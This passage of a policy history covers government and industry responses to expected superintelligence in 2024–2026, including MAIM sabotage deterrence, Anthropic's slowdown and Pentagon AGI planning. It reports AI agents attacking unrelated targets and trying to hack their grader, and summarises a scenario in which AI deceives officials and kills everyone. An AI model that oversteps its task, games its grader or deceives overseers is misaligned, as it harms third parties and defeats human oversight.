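Biden had already taken a more cautious approach. On 24 October 2024 he signed a *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which is nearly 40 pages long according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. His executive order of October 2023 had required his staff to write it, so Aschenbrenner's essays cannot have prompted it.

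Biden's staff agreed with Aschenbrenner about the trend, writing that the forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating". They listed much the same forces as he did: better algorithms, better hardware, more investment and more data. According to the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the memorandum's "fundamental premise" was that advances in the most capable AI would soon matter greatly for national security. Biden told the intelligence agencies to look for threats to the AI industry and told his own staff to help data centres get permits and power.

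One instruction concerned a capability close to recursive self-improvement. The US AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models within 180 days. The tests were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

Aschenbrenner had predicted a merger of the laboratories and severe restrictions on their staff, but Biden left AI development to private companies. He wanted more competition among American developers, easier entry for skilled foreigners, and protection of civil liberties. The tests were voluntary, so a company that declined them faced no penalty under the memorandum.

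In a podcast interview in March 2025, Buchanan said he expected AGI during Trump's presidency, which suggests that at least one senior adviser saw the memorandum as preparation for AGI. But he gave the interview after he had left office and after new reasoning models such as R1 had come out. Most of the memorandum would also have made sense to an official who expected only better versions of the AI of 2024.

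### The case for sabotage

People who also believed in superintelligence raised a strong objection to a Manhattan Project. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that a country that tried to seize a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

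Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that if the United States came close to building a superintelligent machine before China did, China would have good reason to stop the project. The Americans might be able to use the machine to dominate China, or they might lose control of it, in which case it might destroy both countries. China would also have the means to stop the project. Spies could slip errors into the code, hackers could disrupt training, and missiles could hit data centres, which are large and hard to hide. The United States could do the same to China. The three men called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They insisted that they were describing an incentive states already have and were not advocating attacks.

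A simple inequality shows what the threat depends on. A rival gains from sabotage if

s × q × L > R

where s is the probability that sabotage works, q is the probability that the project would otherwise produce superintelligence, L is the rival's loss if it does, and R is the expected cost of retaliation. If L is the survival of the state, even a small q may be enough. But q is the rival's own estimate. If Chinese leaders think superintelligence is a Silicon Valley fantasy, they have no reason to risk a war over it, and the threat does not exist. MAIM works only if officials in both countries take the singularitarian argument seriously, and in 2025 there was little public evidence that China's leaders did.

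*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising, especially if an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage appears imminent, since it would slow both sides down. But it also notes that sabotage could escalate into war and would probably delay progress without stopping it for good. Better cybersecurity could make matters worse, because a state that could no longer disrupt a project quietly could only threaten missile strikes. It would also be hard to know when to act, because although spies can see a data centre under construction, an intelligence explosion driven by software might start inside one that had been operating for months.

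No government publicly adopted MAIM as its strategy in 2025. Its main contribution was to show that people who believe in superintelligence do not have to favour a race. Aschenbrenner argued for getting superintelligence first because the country that did so might dominate the rest. Hendrycks agreed that it might, but thought an open attempt would fail for that reason.

### Vance and the accelerationists

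Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry and that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules because the rules hurt their competitors. The United States refused to sign the summit's joint declaration.

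In May Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario of an intelligence explosion, and was worried about what it described. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, had published it in April with the blogger Scott Alexander and three others. In its month-by-month account, an American company automates its own programming in early 2027, and China steals one of its models. The company's AI systems then speed up research until they make a year's progress in a week, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, officials learn that the machines may be deceiving them but carry on because China is only months behind, and the machines eventually kill everyone. In the other, the officials slow down and regain control.

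Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if the danger became clear. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Vinge made this argument in 1993, and in "AI 2027" the same reasoning leads to the ending in which everyone dies. Vance certainly knew the idea and worried about it, but there is no sign that it changed what the administration did.

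Accelerationists had closer ties to the administration. Effective accelerationism began online in 2022, and its best-known advocate was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". The investor Marc Andreessen made much the same case to a larger audience in October 2023 in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He quoted Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and called preventable deaths caused by slowing AI "a form of murder". He adopted Kurzweil's optimism but left out Good's warning about control. Andreessen endorsed Trump in July 2024 and said in December that he had spent about half his time since the election at Trump's Florida home, helping with the transition. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at his firm, became a White House adviser on AI.

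Andreessen said he endorsed Trump partly because Biden officials had told him in a meeting that a few companies under close government control would run AI and that start-ups were pointless. The October memorandum, which promoted competition, is hard to reconcile with his account. He also had business reasons, since his firm had invested heavily in AI start-ups and cryptocurrency, and both stood to gain from lighter rules. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order a week before the endorsement. Accelerationists probably helped to staff and justify a policy that the party already wanted.

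David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, was also sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong to predict that one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave the rest behind. Instead, he said, several companies had models of similar quality and kept overtaking one another. He was right about this, and it is evidence against a runaway lead having begun by then. It is weaker evidence about the future, because in the theory the runaway comes after AI has taken over most AI research, and people still did most of that research in August 2025.

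### The AI Action Plan

Sacks helped write the AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which the White House published on 23 July 2025. It described a competition for global dominance in AI and contained more than 90 measures. Many would speed up permits for data centres and power plants, remove regulations, or help American companies sell complete AI systems to allies. The plan did not set a goal of building AGI or superintelligence, or propose a government project like the one Aschenbrenner had described.

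A few measures reflected older concerns about safety. The White House wanted research into how AI models work and how to control them, since even their developers did not fully understand them. It also wanted government experts to test the leading models for national security risks. Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Each measure has a practical justification that does not depend on a singularity, since soldiers need reliable software and terrorists might misuse AI long before it surpasses people.

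The administration's decisions about chips are better evidence of its beliefs than the title of the plan. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, which the company had designed to comply with the export controls that began in 2022. It reversed the decision in July, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Sacks argued that the United States would win if the rest of the world ran on American technology, which is a sensible aim in a contest for market share. Someone who expected a lead of a few months to settle the balance of power would be very unlikely to sell a rival the chips it needed to catch up. In 2025 the government was mainly competing for customers, although it had adopted the word "race" and would adopt "superintelligence" in September 2026.

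### Von der Leyen's forecast

A similar forecast reached Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, through AI companies' publicity. She told a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025 that when officials negotiated the previous budget, they had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She did not define human reasoning. She argued that the EU needed to be able to move money quickly because nobody could foresee where technology would be by the end of the next seven-year budget.

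After a request for access to documents, the Commission disclosed that von der Leyen had based her claim mainly on public statements by three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All three run companies that benefit when people expect rapid progress. In November, dozens of researchers asked her to retract the claim, which they called marketing driven by profit and ideology.

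The executives may have been right despite their interest, and in 2025 they knew more than most outsiders about what their next models could do. But the Commission has its own scientific service and could have asked independent experts before its president gave a date. Von der Leyen cited the forecast as a reason for a more flexible budget, although she hardly needed it. In the five years since EU leaders had agreed on the previous budget, Russia had invaded Ukraine and energy prices had soared, neither of which they had planned for.

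## AI companies that expect superintelligence soon, 2025 and 2026

The executives whose forecasts von der Leyen repeated were also spending money based on them. By the end of 2026, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory had all said that superintelligence was close or that the singularity had begun. OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to spending far more on computing than their revenue at the time could cover, though if their sales kept growing quickly, they could pay for it without AGI. Expecting superintelligence soon also gave the companies a reason to slow down, but they did so only slightly. Anthropic delayed one training run by at least six weeks, which by one estimate postponed dangerous AI by two or three days.

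### Has the singularity begun?

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. He described several feedback loops: AI was helping scientists do research, including research on AI, revenue from AI was paying for more data centres, and robots might one day build more robots. He called the first loop a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people were still doing most of the work. He also wrote that OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* interprets that line as partly an attempt to reassure people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was promising a good outcome when a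 bad one was the default.

Altman's claim is hard to test because growth that feeds on itself looks much like ordinary growth at first. He also made a more specific forecast, that systems able to work out new insights would arrive in 2026. In September of that year, OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

In July 2026 Altman and Musk both spoke of the singularity as something that had arrived. Altman had already moved on to what might follow superintelligence, and told a podcast it was the first time in more than a decade that he had thought about "the next thing", according to Fortune (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, replied that neither man had said what he meant by the word. He tried several definitions himself:

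- If the singularity means technology beyond human control, people can still switch the machines off.
- If it means that people merge with computers, as Kurzweil expects, that has not happened.
- If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, AI would have to surpass experts at everything. Marcus had listed ten tasks for a bet on AI's progress, and by his count AI could do no more than two.

Marcus's complaint about definitions is strong, since a chief executive who never defines the singularity can announce it at any time. The tests are less decisive, because Altman had written that a takeoff had started, which could be true years before any machine met Good's definition. Marcus also wrote before the Navier–Stokes result, though he could answer that mathematics is only one of many dimensions of intelligence.

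A month earlier, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had been more precise. In *From AGI to ASI*, they describe artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, which is a stricter standard than Good's. The theoretical upper end of their scale is the ideal agent behind an old formula for intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom worked on the paper. The researchers see four routes from AGI to superintelligence: making AGI larger, inventing a different kind of AI, combining many agents, and recursive improvement.

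Genewein and colleagues estimate that each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power every year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and that algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to tenfold growth a year, the same rate as Aschenbrenner's trend. Ten more years of it would multiply effective compute by ten billion. But spending would then have to grow about 9,500-fold. Even if it started at $100 billion a year, it would exceed the whole of today's world economy within eight years.

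They therefore also calculate what would happen if spending stopped growing. Better chips and algorithms alone would divide the cost of a given task by at least four each year. Even if AI never became more capable, work that costs $1 billion in 2026 would cost less than $1,000 in 2036.

They are much more cautious than Altman about the singularity. They accept that recursive improvement could cause runaway growth, but call it a strong assumption that such growth would last. Shortages and other frictions would normally slow it into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows when. They recommend measuring how much AI research is done by AI, which would be more informative than announcing that the takeoff has begun.

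### Meta's laboratory

Hassabis had once thought that Mark Zuckerberg did not take AI seriously enough. In June 2025 Zuckerberg's company, Meta (formerly Facebook), paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg offered some researchers pay worth more than $100 million, and wrote in July that superintelligence was "now in sight".

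Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta was building data centres early so that it would be ready if superintelligence came soon. If it came later, he said, Meta could use the computers to improve its existing business, and in the worst case it would build more slowly for a while. Meta invested about $72 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and servers. Superintelligence was a stated reason for the spending, but Zuckerberg did not have to be confident that it would come soon, because Meta could use much of the capacity for advertising anyway. Meta also needed to catch up, since the language models it released in April 2025 had disappointed developers.

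In November 2026 Wang wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. According to Common Dreams, he urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence was inevitable and to take "meaningfully different actions" from those it was on course to take. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. The warning is good evidence that Wang had encountered singularitarian ideas, but it doesn't show that they restrained his company, even though he had more power than almost anyone to follow his own advice.

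### What companies told investors

Companies are more careful in a prospectus, the document that describes a business to potential shareholders, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements. Fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of, so a warning in the risk section is weaker evidence of what they believe than a statement about strategy.

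SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and went public in June at a value of about $1.77 trillion. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX told investors that it wanted to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars" and that its technologies would lead to "an age of abundance". It also hoped to help humanity reach "Kardashev Type II status", which means using the entire energy output of the sun. AI accounted for 93% of the company's estimated $28.5 trillion market, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI*.

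Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, argues that a major part of the pitch depended on the imminent arrival of AGI or superintelligence. The language resembles Kurzweil's, but SpaceX's glossary has no entry for either term, and the company gave a more ordinary reason for its most ambitious project, putting data centres in orbit. It said that demand for computing was growing faster than the supply of electricity, and that solar panels in orbit would produce more than five times as much energy for their size as on Earth. This reasoning assumes that many more people will use AI, but it doesn't depend on AI surpassing humans. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that SpaceX also warned that orbital data centres relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable.

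In 2025 SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, yet the company invested $12.7 billion in it, more than in rockets and satellite internet combined. Much of the return may come from Anthropic, a competitor. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. A year of payments at that rate would be almost twelve times the AI business's 2025 revenue.

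In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that if its models helped to build their successors, they might pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes both warnings, but it also quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who said that long lists of risks are common.

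According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of Anthropic's business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. In an earlier draft, Anthropic also said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported. Anthropic had thus made Good's argument part of its business plan, in a document for which it was legally liable.

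The prospectus also changed the balance of power at Anthropic. The founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Whether Anthropic puts safety before profit therefore depends mainly on the founders' convictions.

### Does the spending need AGI?

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. SoftBank, whose earlier bets on the singularity had mostly gone into ordinary companies, took charge of the financing. The partners promised jobs and American leadership in AI, and also mentioned AGI. In November Altman said OpenAI had commitments totalling about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected OpenAI to end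 2025 with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030.

Anthropic's commitments also grew quickly. A draft of its prospectus listed $518 billion for data centres and chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In its securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, though the two totals may not cover the same items.

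A rough calculation shows what Anthropic would need to earn. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Suppose that the $895 billion falls due over eight years and that 60% of revenue can go towards it:

| Yearly growth in revenue | Revenue in the eighth year | Available over eight years | Share of commitments covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $67 billion | $323 billion | 36% |
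| 10% | $144 billion | $507 billion | 57% |
| 23% | $352 billion | $914 billion | 102% |
| 50% | $1,722 billion | $2,979 billion | 333% |

Anthropic could pay if its revenue grew by about 23% a year. That would make it roughly as large as Google's parent company was in 2024, which is very ambitious but does not require AGI. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026. The real margin is thinner than the table shows, because serving more customers would take more chips than the company has ordered.

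Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could lead to defaults. Anthropic warned investors of this risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. With no growth, it would be short by about $72 billion a year. The cash and short-term investments it held in June, plus the $81 billion it raised by selling shares in November, would cover that gap for about three years.

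A company that was certain of its AGI forecasts would probably have bought even more computing power. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little, given that he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Amodei answered that a company that bought on that assumption would go bankrupt if the revenue came even a year late. He believed the forecast but limited his purchases in case it was wrong, so Anthropic's spending reflects its sales at least as much as its beliefs. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion promise was much bolder for the company's size, and Altman had less revenue to support it.

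### Anthropic and the case for slowing down

Amodei avoids the vocabulary of the singularity, and in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he criticised "quasi-religious" ways of thinking about AI risk. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, considers that phrase an unfair attack on people who are more worried than Amodei. But Amodei also wrote in his essay that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself (quoted by Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). Like Good, he expects AI to design its own successors, and he founded a company to make that process safe.

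In February 2025, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was raising money at a valuation of more than $61 billion, he delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet because his staff feared it might help someone make biological weapons. They tested it for almost a week, decided it was less capable than they had feared, and released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It had made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that competition would defeat this kind of promise. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it promised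 to publish regular reports on the risks.

Anthropic gave up some business that spring by keeping its most capable model, Mythos, from general release between February and June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic mainly worried that hackers would use the model to find security flaws, a danger that does not depend on a singularity.

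In September, Amodei (2026) called for a general slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

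Dario Amodei thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and also promised to admit evaluators, while Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Later that month OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests. Anthropic released its next model ten days after Amodei's essay.

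On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a unilateral slowdown. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law require all leading companies to wait, and suggested 60 to 90 days at first.

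Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", estimated the effects with a model of AI progress that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had built. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median figures:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks until AI does all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
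| Waiting 60 to 90 days with every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's researchers can still improve algorithms and run experiments during the six weeks, so they lose only the benefit of having the new model earlier. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The model behind it also has wide margins of error, so comparing the measures is more useful than the exact number of days. Amodei considered six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Both men can be right, because Anthropic may lose part of its lead even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

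Lifland wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because he thought making the risk very small would take many years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and wrote that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85.

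Amodei's reasons for not stopping are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are enormous, and that he believes people can build it safely. He promises to stop if he ever concludes that they can't. He also argues for a "Race to the Top", in which a successful and careful company pushes its rivals to adopt its safety practices, partly by competing for the same staff. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely. The argument for Anthropic depends heavily on that belief, because a careful company does little good if AI can't be built safely.

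Other critics rejected the whole strategy. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the promise it had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including both safety researchers and supporters of faster AI development.

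Some people doubt that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. David Sacks accused the company in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would hurt its competitors, but Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought its founders were sincere. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues more specifically that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress in October was much weaker than Amodei's later proposals. The bill would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

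Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. This is evidence that the delay happened, because the company would have risked a lawsuit if the statement was false. But Anthropic gave protection against theft as the reason, and any company would want to protect such valuable software. Improving alignment is a reason more specific to Anthropic's beliefs, although customers also dislike models that misbehave. The expectation of superintelligence therefore probably lengthened the delay, but Anthropic might have delayed the run without it.

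Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, partly because funds that track a major stock index had to buy them that afternoon. A longer delay would be a harder test of Anthropic's beliefs. Amodei has said he will extend this one if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

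## The Pentagon and China's army prepare for AGI, 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon became a major customer of the AI companies in 2025 and 2026. Most of its planning was about using their existing models more widely and updating them faster. It put much less effort into planning for AGI, and Congress had to order it to do so. In China, two scholars at the army's highest academy wrote that AGI would change war more than engines or computer networks had, but there is little sign that the army planned on that basis.

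### The AI Futures Steering Committee

In July 2025 Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced a bill to create an *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (Rounds, 2025) at the Pentagon. Two years earlier he had been one of the senators with an Open Philanthropy fellow working on AI, though this shows only that they had contact. Congress put a similar committee into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Lawmakers named it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI in the text.

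The committee has to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It also has to:

- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from today's leading models to chips that imitate the brain
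- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against it
- work out how more general AI would affect commanders, and whether people could still override it
- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure that the Pentagon would need

The deputy defence secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Congress designated eleven other members by post, including the second-ranking officer of each service and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The defence secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and it must meet at least every three months. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

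It is unclear what the committee has done so far. It does not have to publish anything before the January report, so the lack of news is not evidence that it has been idle.

Congress defined "innovation ecosystem" in section 1535 but not AGI, so the committee will have to choose its own definition. A strict definition could put AGI decades away, while the best models of late 2026 might already meet a loose one. DefenseScoop's article on the bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), used IBM's definition, AI that can match or exceed people at any task. Congress also did not mention superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, although the committee can add technologies to its list.

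The committee would have no purpose if nobody expected AGI, so here the expectation changed a law. The change was small. Section 1535 gives the committee no money, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many meant to speed up the adoption of AI. Some people in Congress wanted to go further. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, offered an amendment to the next defence act, *Modifications to Joint Artificial Intelligence Research, Development, and Transition Activities* (Harrigan, 2026). It proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" and a study of an AGI project that the Pentagon would lead.

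### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND had given the most careful version of the case for such planning in February 2025. They described five problems that AGI would create for national security:

1. A country might suddenly acquire a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defences all at once.
2. AGI might shift the balance of power more slowly, by making some economies and armies much more productive than others. The country that used it best could then gain more than the country that built it first.
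3. People without expertise might be able to make weapons of mass destruction.
4. AI systems might act on their own in ways that people could not control.
5. Governments might race one another, or attack, because they feared that a rival was about to get AGI. This could happen even if nobody ever built it.

Mitre did not claim to know when AGI would arrive. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interviewer asked him how AI was most likely to develop over the next five years, and he answered, "To be honest, I don't know." He still wanted the government to prepare because the consequences would be so large. Obama's science council had treated a similarly uncertain forecast in 2016 as a reason to change little. Mitre and Predd thought the government needed to plan because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Mitre gave the example of a Manhattan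 Project for AGI, which might keep the United States ahead but could also provoke China into a race. A moratorium would reduce the danger of a machine escaping control but might let another country overtake the United States.

An official can accept this argument without being a singularitarian, because it requires only a modest chance of AGI. Of Mitre and Predd's problems, only the wonder weapon comes close to what Aschenbrenner feared, and even that does not require an intelligence explosion. Several of the steering committee's tasks resemble these problems, particularly the tasks concerning surprise by an adversary and human control. Perhaps anyone who thinks about AGI and war for long arrives at a similar list. But Mitre was well placed to be heard, because he had helped set up the Pentagon's AI office before he joined RAND.

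### "Speed wins"

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued its own AI strategy on 9 January 2026, three weeks after Congress had ordered it to think about AGI. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and began with seven projects:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
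| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterring enemies with changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Leading commercial models for three million soldiers and civilian staff |
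| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Some of these descriptions are vague, and Hegseth gave few details. Breaking Defense (2026) suggests that Swarm Forge might coordinate defences against missiles and drones at superhuman speed. That would be a modern form of the automation navies have used for decades. Ender's Foundry is named after *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about a boy who trains for war in simulations.

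Hegseth justified the projects mainly by rivalry and the speed of commercial AI. He described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins", and complained that the Pentagon could not work with models months or years old. He ordered officials to make each new model available within 30 days of its public release. A new board would meet every month to remove obstacles and could waive any rule not set by statute.

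The words AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement do not appear in the six public pages of the strategy. The Pentagon may have plans for AGI in the classified annex, but the public reasoning does not resemble Aschenbrenner's or Good's. Hegseth expected AI to redefine military affairs "over the next decade", a much longer timescale than Amodei's one or two years. He also expected the race to have no end point, with the armed forces replacing their models every month or so for the foreseeable future.

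The strategy uses the vocabulary of AI safety in one sentence, where Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, but Hegseth did not define the term. If he meant the same thing, he knew the argument that imperfectly aligned machines are dangerous and decided to accept the danger. That decision was defensible for many office tasks done with the chatbots of January 2026, but it is much harder to defend for the agents that would help to choose targets. The strategy does not set a level of capability above which more caution would be needed.

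The strategy led to much wider use of AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI before, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He was speaking eleven days after Amodei had called for a slowdown, which Stanley rejected as "unilateral disarmament". His argument is close to Vinge's against bans, and American officials have made it about most weapons since the Cold War.

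### A new command and a study of future war

In a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would have a four-star commander and be ready by 1 October 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). The United States had 11 such commands and had last added one, for space, in 2019. Until the new command opens, a preparatory effort called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to test drones and other robots, in combat where possible.

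Hegseth's main reason for the new command was that the Pentagon bought weapons too slowly. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He pointed to Ukraine, where both armies keep changing their drones to get around each other's defences. He was worried about the months between one version of a drone and the next, whereas hyperwar and the battlefield singularity concern decisions during a fight. Faster purchasing can shorten those months without taking a person out of any decision to fire.

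Hegseth also listed superintelligence, along with cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, among the things that "have enabled the proliferation of low-cost, high-precision strike", according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Superintelligence in the usual sense cannot have made the drones over Ukraine cheap. He seems to have been following Trump's order of the day before, which made "superintelligence" the official word for AI.

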